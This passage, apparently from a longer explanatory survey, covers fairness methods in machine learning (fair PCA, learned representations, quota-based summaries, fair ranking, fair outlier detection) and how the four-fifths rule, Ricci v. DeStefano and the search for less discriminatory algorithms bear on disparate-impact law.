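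On the face data, which had 1,764 features, the gap in error between women and men reached about 10% of the total error when PCA kept 20 dimensions. The fair version gave both sexes a loss roughly midway between their losses under ordinary PCA, so the loss fell for women and rose for men. The algorithm may need one dimension more than the user asked for, which is the extra dimension in the paper's title.

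Later work has made this approach faster and easier to interpret. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) adds directions one by one. On the COMPAS data with two groups, each added direction gave both groups the same loss at every size below eight dimensions, and the method ran in under three seconds on every data set tested. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) shows that a related criterion, which penalises the worst-off group's loss, amounts to ordinary PCA after reweighting the groups with weights determined by the data.

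This kind of fairness is largely separate from disparate impact. Samadi and colleagues defend it partly as a matter of how data portray people, apart from who gets a job or a loan. PCA could still hurt a group later if a classifier makes more mistakes about people whose features were preserved less accurately.

### Learned representations

A projection is a simple kind of *representation*, a new description of each person that later programs use in place of the original features. According to Kleindessner and colleagues, research on fair representations began with a 2013 paper by Zemel and co-authors. The method in that paper learns a set of *prototypes*, or typical cases, and gives each person a probability of being assigned to each one. These probabilities should preserve as much information as possible about the person, except which group they belong to.

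Suppose there are two prototypes, and the members of each group have an average probability of 60% of being assigned to the first. If a program draws one prototype for each person using these probabilities and outputs only that prototype, the output is independent of group, just as membership in a proportional cluster is. Any later decision based only on this output satisfies demographic parity on average.

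Many later methods train two neural networks against each other. One produces the representation, and the other, the *adversary*, predicts the group from it. Training rewards the first network when the adversary fails. These pairs of networks are often hard to train, and even when the adversary fails, a stronger one might succeed. Kleindessner and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which stronger adversaries recovered the group from supposedly fair representations. A failed prediction by Feldman and colleagues' auditor is inconclusive for the same reason.

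Other researchers aim only to stop linear classifiers from guessing the group, for example by repeatedly training one to do so and deleting the direction it used. *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (2023) deletes the direction in which the groups' averages differ, then a chosen number of the directions in which their spreads differ most. This would leave nothing in the example, which has only two features.

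Kleindessner and colleagues compared several methods on the Adult Income dataset. They reduced 97 features to ten, then predicted income. The gaps are differences between men's and women's selection rates, in percentage points. The test follows an earlier paper's setup, so the accuracies can be compared only with one another.

| Representation | Accuracy, straight boundary | Gap | Accuracy, curved boundary | Gap |
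|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7% | 18 | 93.6% | 16 |
| Equal means | 81.3% | 4 | 93.4% | 16 |
| Equal means, similar spread | 75.1% | 0 | 86.9% | 9 |
| Whole distributions matched, strictest setting | 75.1% | 0 | 83.6% | 5 |
| Curved version of equal means | 78.3% | 2 | 79.9% | 4 |

Equalizing the group means removed most of the gap for the straight boundary but none of it for the curved one. The two zeros come from classifiers that were no more accurate than predicting the lower income for everyone, which is correct about 75.1% of the time. Every method that reduced the curved boundary's gap to five points or less also lowered accuracy by at least ten points. Some of that loss is unavoidable when base rates differ.

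A fair representation is attractive because one organisation can prepare it and others can use it for purposes nobody foresaw. On this evidence, the organisation could not promise much about fairness if a user had a more powerful classifier.

### Summaries with quotas

*Data summarisation* picks a small set of items to represent the whole. For example, a search for pictures of chief executives may match thousands of images, but the user will look at only ten. One method is to run k-center clustering and show only the centres, so that every item is close to one in the summary.

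*Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) fixes the number of centres chosen from each group. If 70% of chief executives are men, a ten-picture summary should show three women. Balanced clusters would not ensure this, because every cluster could contain both sexes and still have a man at its centre.

Their algorithm first picks centres without regard to group. If one group has too many, the algorithm replaces some of that group's centres with members of the other group from the same clusters. Suppose there are women at 0 and 10 on a line and men at 1 and 9, and the summary needs one of each. An ordinary algorithm may pick both women. Swapping the woman at 10 for the man at 9 meets the quota and keeps everyone within a distance of 1 of a centre. When no more swaps are possible, the clusters whose centres belong to the overrepresented group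 contain only members of that group, and the algorithm chooses fewer centres for those clusters.

For two groups, the greatest distance to a centre is at most five times the optimum. This limit rises with the number of groups, to 47 times the optimum for five, but the researchers found no factor above 8, even when they looked for bad cases. An older method guarantees a factor of 3 for any number of groups, but it averaged 230 seconds on 250 points, while the newer one took less than a hundredth of a second. *How to Solve Fair k-Center in Massive Data Models* (2020) extends the approach to data that arrive one item at a time or are spread over several computers.

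In a small demonstration, the researchers chose four pictures to summarise 14 photographs of doctors, seven of women and seven of men. Every summary they show from the ordinary algorithm contained three or four women, and the quota corrected this. On larger data sets, meeting the quotas increased the greatest distance only modestly. Running the ordinary algorithm on each group separately also increased it only modestly, but this cruder approach has no guarantee.

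If the quotas match the groups' shares of the data, each group's items have the same chance of selection, which is demographic parity. But Kleindessner and colleagues also allow equal quotas, for instance to show that being a chief executive has nothing to do with gender. In one experiment, they summarized the Adult data by choosing 50 records from each of five racial categories. The largest category had 21,391 records and the smallest 214, so a record in the smallest was 100 times as likely to be chosen, which gives an impact ratio of 0.01.

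### Rankings

Recruiters often read a ranked list from the top and stop when they have seen enough, so equal selection rates over the whole list do little to help people near the bottom. Independence would require each group to have its expected share in every *prefix* of the list (the first place, the first two, the first three and so on).

Suppose 60 people from group A and 40 from group B apply, and a program lists the best ten in the order A, A, A, A, B, A, B, A, B, B. The list includes 10% of each group, so its impact ratio is 1. But anyone who interviews only the top three will interview nobody from group B.

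| Places read | From B | Impact ratio | B's share, rounded down | Minimum under a statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The four-fifths rule doesn't work for such short lists. With one member of group B in the top three, the ratio is 0.75, and with two it is 0.33, so no possible top three would pass. Researchers therefore use rules about how many members of each group appear. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum for each group in the top $k$ places. If group B's minimum share is 40%, it must have at least one of the top three places (40% of three is 1.2, rounded down). The example fails because group B has none.

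*FA*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a more lenient statistical test. It treats each place as a coin toss that picks the protected group with probability $p$, here a minimum share between 0 and 1. A prefix fails if the chance of getting that few protected candidates or fewer is at most, say, 10%. At $p = 0.4$, the chance of none in three places is $0.6^3$, or about 22%, so the example's top three passes. The test requires one protected candidate by the fifth place and a second by the ninth, and the example meets both requirements. To reject any top three without a protected candidate, a user would have to raise $p$ to about 0.54, so a recruiter who interviews only three people might reasonably prefer the rounding rule.

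Testing every prefix separately gives a list produced by fair coin tosses many chances to fail by bad luck. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each test more lenient. For a list of 100 places with $p = 0.5$, each test has to use a significance level of about 2% to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 10%.

The algorithm keeps the two groups in separate queues, each ordered by score. For each place in the ranking, it takes the best remaining candidate from either queue, unless the test requires a protected candidate, in which case it takes the best of those. Candidates stay in score order within each group, but the algorithm needs each candidate's group membership as input.

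The researchers found few women near the top of some search results on XING, a job site used mainly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, searches for economists and for copywriters each returned one woman in the top ten, although women made up 27% of the top 40. With $p = 0.4$ and before the correction for repeated tests, both lists fail, because the copywriter list has no woman in the first five places and the economist list has only one in the first nine.

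In a larger experiment, they ranked about 18,000 people from the COMPAS data and selected the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending, who might be candidates for a reduced sentence. African Americans made up 51% of the pool and 25% of the people selected, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.3. With $p = 0.5$, their share rose to 46% and the ratio to about 0.8. A standard measure of ranking quality, which gives most weight to the top places, fell only from 1 to 0.986. These aggregate figures don't show how much the change hurt some individuals. The person hurt most, by the researchers' measure, dropped 319 places. The quality measure also assumes that the disputed COMPAS scores are accurate.

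### Outlier detection

An *outlier detector* scores each record by how unusual it is and flags those with the highest scores. Banks and insurers use them to look for fraud when they have no reliable record of past cases. A high score is a burden because flagged people may face an audit or a police stop.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, point out that outlier detectors are designed to find rare things, and that members of a minority are rare by definition. They used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. Like PCA, it learns to reproduce common patterns well, and the detector uses the reconstruction error as the outlier score. In simulated data, the smaller they made one group, the higher its scores rose and the more often the detector flagged its members. In such a detector, unequal errors like those Samadi and colleagues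 found in PCA would lead directly to unequal treatment.

Suppose an insurer receives 900 claims from group A and 100 from group B, and 5% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. An outlier detector flags 30 claims from A (3.3%) and 20 from B (20%) for audit. Group B has five fraudulent claims, so at least 15 of its honest claimants face an audit. Group A has 45, so at least 15 fraudulent claims get through. *Equal flagging rates*, the version of demographic parity for this task, would mean dividing the same 50 flags into 45 for A and 5 for B.

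As with Boston's drug tests, the four-fifths rule would miss this disparity if the insurer compared the shares of each group that it did not flag. Those shares are 96.7% for group A and 80% for group B, a ratio of 0.83.

As in hiring, a detector can reach equal rates through careless choices, such as flagging the 45 fraudulent claims from group A and five random claims from group B. Shekhar and colleagues call this "laziness". Their method roughly keeps the original detector's order within each group, so that the most suspicious claims in each group stay at the top. This assumes that the detector compares people within a group correctly even though it compares the groups badly, which nobody can check without labels.

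The researchers reject the simplest way to meet both requirements, flagging the top 5% of each group, because it uses group membership in the decision. Instead, they add two terms to the autoencoder's training loss. One penalizes correlation between scores and group membership, and the other penalizes changes in the order within each group. The trained detector doesn't need group membership as an input. But zero correlation does not guarantee equal flagging rates, for the same reason that Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit does not guarantee parity.

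On six data sets, four real and two synthetic, the method flagged the majority and minority at nearly equal rates. Each data set had four majority members for every minority member and 5% outliers overall. The method scored about five times better than its nearest rival on the researchers' fairness measure. The rivals included Feldman and colleagues' data repair and two kinds of fair representation, so preparing the data separately from the task worked less well here. Detection was about as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate, because the original detector had wrongly flagged many minority members.

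The strongest reason for equal flagging is that rarity alone is not evidence of fraud. If the true rates of fraud differ, however, equal flagging forces mistakes, as parity does in hiring. An insurer could try to find out whether the rates differ by auditing a random sample of claims. Auditing only flagged claims would not answer that question, and if the insurer later used the results as training labels, any excess attention to group B could carry over into the next program.

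### Where there is a favourable outcome

The p%-rule needs a countable outcome that is good for the person. A ranking has such an outcome when a high place leads to an interview, though the count depends on how far down the list people read. In outlier detection, the favourable outcome is not being flagged when a flag leads to an audit. If a hospital used the same program to find patients who needed urgent help, being flagged would be the favourable outcome.

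A summary includes only some of the records, so its selection rates can be compared across groups. But a doctor whose photograph appears in a summary of search results usually gains nothing from it, and a quota mainly affects what viewers think doctors look like. Projections and learned representations give each person new coordinates, so there are no selection rates to compare until someone uses those coordinates to make a decision.

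## Whether meeting the ratio meets the legal standard

A developer who has adjusted a hiring program until its impact ratio reaches 0.8 may conclude that it has no unlawful disparate impact. This follows only if three premises are true:

1. The data contain the people whom a court would compare.
2. The measured output is the practice that a plaintiff would challenge.
3. A ratio of at least 0.8 means that the disparity is too small to matter.

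Meeting the ratio can defeat a plaintiff's case at the first of the three legal steps, so that the employer has nothing to justify, but only if the ratio was calculated for the right people and the right decision. Developers often calculate it on old or public data, while a court looks at the employer's own applicants or at the people who could have applied. Developers may also measure the wrong output. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, good promotion figures did not excuse the disparate impact of a written test that candidates had to pass first.

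The size of the ratio can mislead too. Suppose the employer in the hiring example selects 400 of 800 people from group A and 80 of 200 from group B. The ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes. But group B receives 16 fewer places than it would on average in a lottery. That shortfall is about 2.5 standard deviations, which a court could accept as evidence of a disparity.

Inferring a violation from a ratio below 0.8 requires even more support, none of which the formula provides. Chance must be an unlikely explanation for the gap, and an identifiable practice must have caused it. The employer must also have either failed to justify the practice or refused a less discriminatory alternative.

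### From a screening rule to a definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists mistook one small part of discrimination law for the whole. They trace how the definition used by Feldman and colleagues departed from the wording of the 1978 Guidelines. Under the Guidelines, agencies "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence, but the later definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself. The definition also covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not just employment decisions, and any attribute with two values, not just race, sex and ethnic group. It uses the majority as the standard of comparison instead of the group with the highest selection rate.

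The change from evidence to definition does the most damage, because it removes everything that a court would ask next. Replacing the highest-rated group with the majority is easier to undo, and Watkins and colleagues recommend a symmetric ratio like the one in the p%-rule. (Their algebra slips here. They give the upper limit of the ratio as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, when it should be 1/0.8, or 1.25.)

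Watkins and colleagues also describe choices that a court makes before it calculates anything. To decide whether women are underrepresented among firefighters serving Brooklyn, it could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. It must then choose a statistical test, and two respectable tests occasionally disagree. Watkins and colleagues rightly conclude that a low ratio is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a finding of disparate impact. But they go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant, since the Supreme Court compared pass rates with the 80% standard in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

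Software has spread the definition. By February 2022, users had downloaded four open-source fairness toolkits more than 670,000 times. Over half the downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which reports the number as a "selection rate ratio" and sets no recommended threshold. The other three recommended 80%. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, described it as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC, which it has never been. Another, Aequitas, applied the same limits to false positive rates, which the Guidelines do not mention. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

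Somebody still has to decide which systems to investigate, and the ratio is an easy way to do it. It needs no labels, and a developer can calculate it before the program has rejected anyone. The agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for much the same reason. Briscoe and Gebremedhin, who think the ratio is inadequate as a legal measure, still call it "useful as a flag". The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci* supports this use, because the justices said that the city had to look hard at its exams given the low pass rates. Most of Watkins and colleagues' criticism is compatible with calculating the ratio, as long as nobody calls the result a legal finding.

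### The Objective Fairness Index

Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose a measure that is meant to reflect the law's tolerance of accurate, job-related tests. It builds on the gap between each group's selection rate and its base rate, mentioned earlier. The *Objective Fairness Index* is the difference between the two groups' gaps:

$$\text{OFI} = (s_A - b_A) - (s_B - b_B),$$

where $s$ is a group's selection rate and $b$ is its base rate. An index of zero means that neither group did better than the other relative to its labels.

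A simplified version of *Ricci* illustrates the index. One group has 6 candidates, 1 of them qualified, and the other has 18, 7 of them qualified.

| | Promoted from group of 6 | Promoted from group of 18 | Impact ratio | OFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer uses the test | 1 | 8 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Employer discards the test | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.22 |

When nobody is promoted, the two selection rates are equal, so the outcome doesn't violate the p%-rule. The index is further from zero when the employer discards the test, because more members of the larger group lose a promotion they had earned. This result agrees with the Court's decision.

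The index is less convincing as a pass-or-fail test for employers. Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest a limit of 0.3 in either direction, which they derive from the spread of the index across all possible tables of correct and incorrect predictions. The discarded test would pass under that limit. If half of each group were qualified, the employer in the hiring example would also pass, with an index of 0.2, even though it would have turned away at least 40 of the 100 qualified candidates in group B.

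The index also shares a weakness with proportional equality. If the base rates are 50% and 30% and an employer hires only unqualified people, 400 from group A and 60 from group B, its index is exactly zero, even though an objective-testing standard should reject its method.

The index can still show a disadvantage that the ratio misses. In one experiment, a program predicted who was employed, using census data from Georgia. Pacific Islanders did better than the other group in seven of eight comparisons by the impact ratio, but worse in six of the eight by the index, because the program's predictions for them compared less favourably with their actual employment.

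### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm \$100,000 to design the exams. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and surveyed them about their work. They included extra minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not favour white candidates.

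| Exam | White candidates passing | Black candidates passing | Hispanic candidates passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

For Black candidates, the impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.59. The promotions would have been even more unequal, because the city charter limited each choice to the three highest scorers, so the city could not have considered a Black candidate for any of the 15 vacancies.

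Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The civil service board split two to two, so the results did not take effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued the city for disparate treatment.

The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that everyone had taken the same test and nobody had been promoted, so the city had not treated anyone differently by race. In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, five to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, and that a good motive did not change this.

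The Court then had to reconcile Title VII's two prohibitions. The firefighters argued that an employer may never intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact, or may do so only if it is actually breaking the law. Kennedy thought this would bring voluntary compliance almost to a standstill. The city argued that an honest belief in the need to act should be enough, which Kennedy thought would lead to quotas in practice. The Court settled on a standard between the two. Before taking this kind of race-conscious action, an employer must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

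The Court accepted that the pass rates were well below the 80% standard and enough to begin a disparate-impact case, but called this "far from a strong basis in evidence" that the city would have lost it. The Court considered the exams job-related, and the city had never asked for the technical report provided for in its contract with the consultants.

The city also had not shown that it had an equally valid alternative. Counting the oral exam for 70% of the mark instead of 40% would have let it consider three Black candidates, but nobody had shown that this formula was as good at identifying officers. Rounding the scores and treating equal marks as ties would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that doing this after seeing the results, to raise minority candidates' standing, would illegally adjust scores by race.

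Under the decision, employers can clearly still consider how to design a test, before giving it, so that people of every race have a fair chance. The court objected to the city changing the outcome after candidates had prepared for a known test and the city had seen who passed.

### Which technical methods resemble New Haven's decision

Separate thresholds and group-specific data repair come closest to what the Court condemned, because both can treat two applicants with the same raw score differently. Planning these methods in advance would avoid the surprise that New Haven's firefighters suffered, but Title VII bans adjusting employment test scores by race or sex even when the adjustment is planned in advance.

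Fair clustering raises a similar problem, though it is harder to see. In the earlier example of four points on a line, fair clustering assigns the blue point at 10 to the more distant of two centres because of its colour. If an employer interviewed everyone in one cluster, an applicant could likewise gain or lose an interview because of their protected group.

Chierichetti and colleagues describe disparate impact as the principle that decisions should neither use protected attributes explicitly nor have disproportionately different results. The ban on explicit use belongs to disparate treatment. Yet on the next page they write that "we must explicitly use the protected attribute to find a fair solution". When clusters influence later decisions, the protected attribute used to form them influences those decisions too, even if the clustering algorithm itself decides nothing about anyone.

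Methods that use the sensitive attribute only during training look legally safer, because the employer chooses one formula at the design stage and applies it to every applicant. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, accept that this fits well with *Ricci*. An employer that scored its applicants, disliked the ratio and retrained the program before making offers would be in a weaker position, because it would be replacing a completed test. Even at the design stage, it is unclear whether the Court's language about giving individuals a fair opportunity covers choosing weights to reach a numerical target.

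### Hair length and work experience

Lipton and colleagues argue that training-only methods can bring back unequal treatment through proxies. They simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. In the simulation, past managers had hired based only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but longer on average for women.

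The researchers trained a classifier with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have had under the old practice, and several long-haired men gained jobs.

The constraint pushes the groups' average scores together, and men have 6 more years of experience on average. If women's hair is 10 centimetres longer on average, the average scores are equal when each centimetre counts as much as 0.6 years of experience. A man with 8 years' experience and 20 centimetres of hair then scores 8 + 12 = 20, while a woman with 12 years' experience and 5 centimetres of hair scores 12 + 3 = 15.

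The method depends on some feature that distinguishes the groups. An employer would not knowingly use hair length, but without it, experience would be the only feature, and a single cut-off could equalise the two hiring rates only by hiring almost everyone or almost no one.

A second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained on half the data and tested on the rest. The features only weakly predicted gender, mainly through the applicants' countries and fields of interest.

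An ordinary classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the covariance constraint raised this to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. The constraint also changed 43 students' decisions from admission to rejection. Five of these students were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective (2020)* points out that such a method rewards applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants, including women, in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning.

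Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy as the constrained classifier, a trivial improvement. More importantly, separate thresholds could raise the figure to about 100% while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, whereas the constraint could not raise it that high at all.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to satisfy a p%-rule. Once the number of people to select from each group is fixed, an employer makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the people in each group who are most likely to succeed. A classifier without access to group membership either chooses the same people or does worse. The proof assumes that the employer knows each person's probability of success exactly, and no real employer does.

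The researchers repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The figures are the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The separate thresholds match the accuracy of the training-only method.

| Data set | Ordinary classifier | Training only | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100% |
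| Employees leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The Income result probably understates what the constraint can do. Zafar and colleagues came close to parity on census data from the same source, so the failure may come from how the later team ran the method. On Credit, the constrained classifier's accuracy had fallen from 82% to 74%, which made it easier for separate thresholds to be more accurate.

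If the features reveal everyone's group, a sufficiently flexible method that uses group membership only in training can exactly reproduce the effect of separate thresholds for each group. Lipton and colleagues see no reason to regard such a method as less legally suspect than the thresholds themselves. If the features reveal the group only partly, the method helps and harms people according to how typical of their group they appear. Developers also have an incentive to add features that predict only group membership. Openly setting separate thresholds avoids these problems and keeps candidates in order within each group, but the law bars employers from doing this for employment tests.

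### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An employer may be able to avoid this choice by finding another model that is just as accurate and has a smaller disparity. Suppose half of each group in the hiring example would do the job well. There are then 500 good candidates for 460 jobs, so the employer must turn away at least 40 of them. Two programs that each make only these 40 mistakes can have different selection rates. One rejects 40 good candidates from group B, so it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The other rejects 32 from group A and 8 from group B, so it selects 46% of each group.

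Researchers call the existence of such alternatives *model multiplicity*. The models may also work quite differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms (2025)* gives the example of a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reaching similar accuracy. Even retraining the same kind of model with a different random starting point can change some people's results.

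*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to look for such models. Developers already train and compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so comparing selection rates as well would add little work. Plaintiffs can rarely make this comparison. An employer, according to the paper, cannot call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with less disparate impact.

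Black and colleagues find some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and the 1978 Guidelines told employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. But in 1991 Congress gave the plaintiff the burden of demonstrating an alternative, so a court would have to find the employer's duty to look for one in the words "business necessity". Black and colleagues also hoped that the EEOC would adopt this duty in guidance, but the federal withdrawals have made that unlikely.

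Their main practical example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applications and voluntarily accepted an independent monitor. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It tried other combinations of the model's features and training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities. The monitor considered these models as good as Upstart's own because their measured performance was within the margin of uncertainty around that of Upstart's model.

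Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The search had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. The case shows that alternatives can be found in a commercial system. It also shows that finding one depends heavily on the margin within which two models count as equally accurate, and the parties never agreed on that margin.

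### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that high accuracy and low disparity on existing data cannot establish that an algorithm is a real less discriminatory alternative. Anyone with the records can write a rule that memorises the right answer for every past applicant and selects an equal share of current applicants from each group. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it would be useless for the next applicant. The paper therefore defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller disparity.

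They also calculated when accuracy makes some disparity unavoidable. They measure a classifier's usefulness, $U$, as the share of good candidates it selects minus $\lambda$ times the share of poor candidates it selects, where $\lambda$ reflects how costly a bad selection is. If group A has the higher base rate, an equally useful alternative with no disparity exists whenever $U$ is at most

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_B}{n_-}\right)(b_A - b_B).$$

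Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and poor candidates. In the version of the hiring example with base rates of 50% and 30%, there are 460 good candidates and 540 poor ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is

$$U^* = 1 - \frac{200}{540} \times 0.2 \approx 0.93.$$

This is the usefulness of hiring every good candidate plus 40 poor ones from group B. A classifier that selects 80% of good candidates and 20% of poor ones has a usefulness of only 0.6, so its owner could not claim that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem's benchmark is a set of decisions made by someone who already knows who is good. The theorem does not show that a program could make those decisions from the features on an application.

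Finding the least discriminatory option is NP-hard even with full information about the population, though a program with that information can approximate it as closely as the user likes. Laufer and colleagues tried a search that any company could run. They retrained models on random samples of the data or with new random starting points, kept the one of 100 with the smallest disparity, and tested it on new data. These are the average changes on Adult Income compared with a typical model from the same search.

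| Model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random starting point | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. On German Credit, which is much smaller and started with little disparity, the search produced no reliable reduction. Even the best result on Adult Income is modest compared with the gaps of around 20 points that other researchers have reported on those data. Retraining explores only close variants of one model, and changing the features or the target might reduce disparity more.

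The search also regularly missed the model that turned out best on fresh data. For the random forests, it picked the best one only 30% to 37% of the time. A plaintiff could therefore search an honest developer's files and find a rejected model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing companies for having rejected such a model.

Companies have complained that such a search has no natural end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The company states in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a reduction in disparity is worth. After each new model, the method calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from training one more, and the company may stop when an improvement of that size would be worth less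 than the training cost. On public credit and housing data, the true gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

A company could show this calculation to a court, but, as Hays and colleagues acknowledge, it would prove only that repeating one training procedure had stopped helping. The company would also have chosen how much value to place on a fairer result, and regulators have given little guidance on that choice. In 2020 the federal housing department said that companies need not accept alternatives with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

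### Whether the search is disparate treatment

A company that chooses a model for its effect on racial groups is considering race. Some people therefore believe that *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions, rules out searching for models this way. Black and colleagues reply that the case concerned the Equal Protection Clause, which does not directly bind private companies, and the use of race in decisions about individuals. A developer choosing between two models makes no decision about any individual, and neither model needs to know an applicant's race. Black and colleagues regard this choice as pursuing equality by neutral means, which the law has long allowed.

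The objectors have a better argument under *Ricci*. New Haven also applied one rule to everyone when it discarded the whole exam, and the Court still found that it had acted because of race. Some applicants whom the first model would have selected will lose out under the second, and they could argue that the company changed models because of the racial make-up of those selected.

The best answer to this objection is based on timing. A company that compares models before it scores any real applicants has not upset anyone's expectations, and it is doing roughly what the Court said employers may do when they design a test. The answer is much weaker for a company that replaces a model after seeing who would get the jobs. It also would not satisfy the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which objected in a 2026 opinion to the group-by-group analysis that any such search requires.

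Black and colleagues also distinguish choosing among models from training a model to equalise selection rates, which they concede may raise legal concerns. The distinction is clear when a company compares a few models that it built for other reasons. It becomes less clear as the search grows, because a program that tries thousands of combinations of features and keeps the one with the smallest disparity may produce much the same model as a fairness constraint would. If hair length is one of those features, for example, the selected model may favour people with longer hair.
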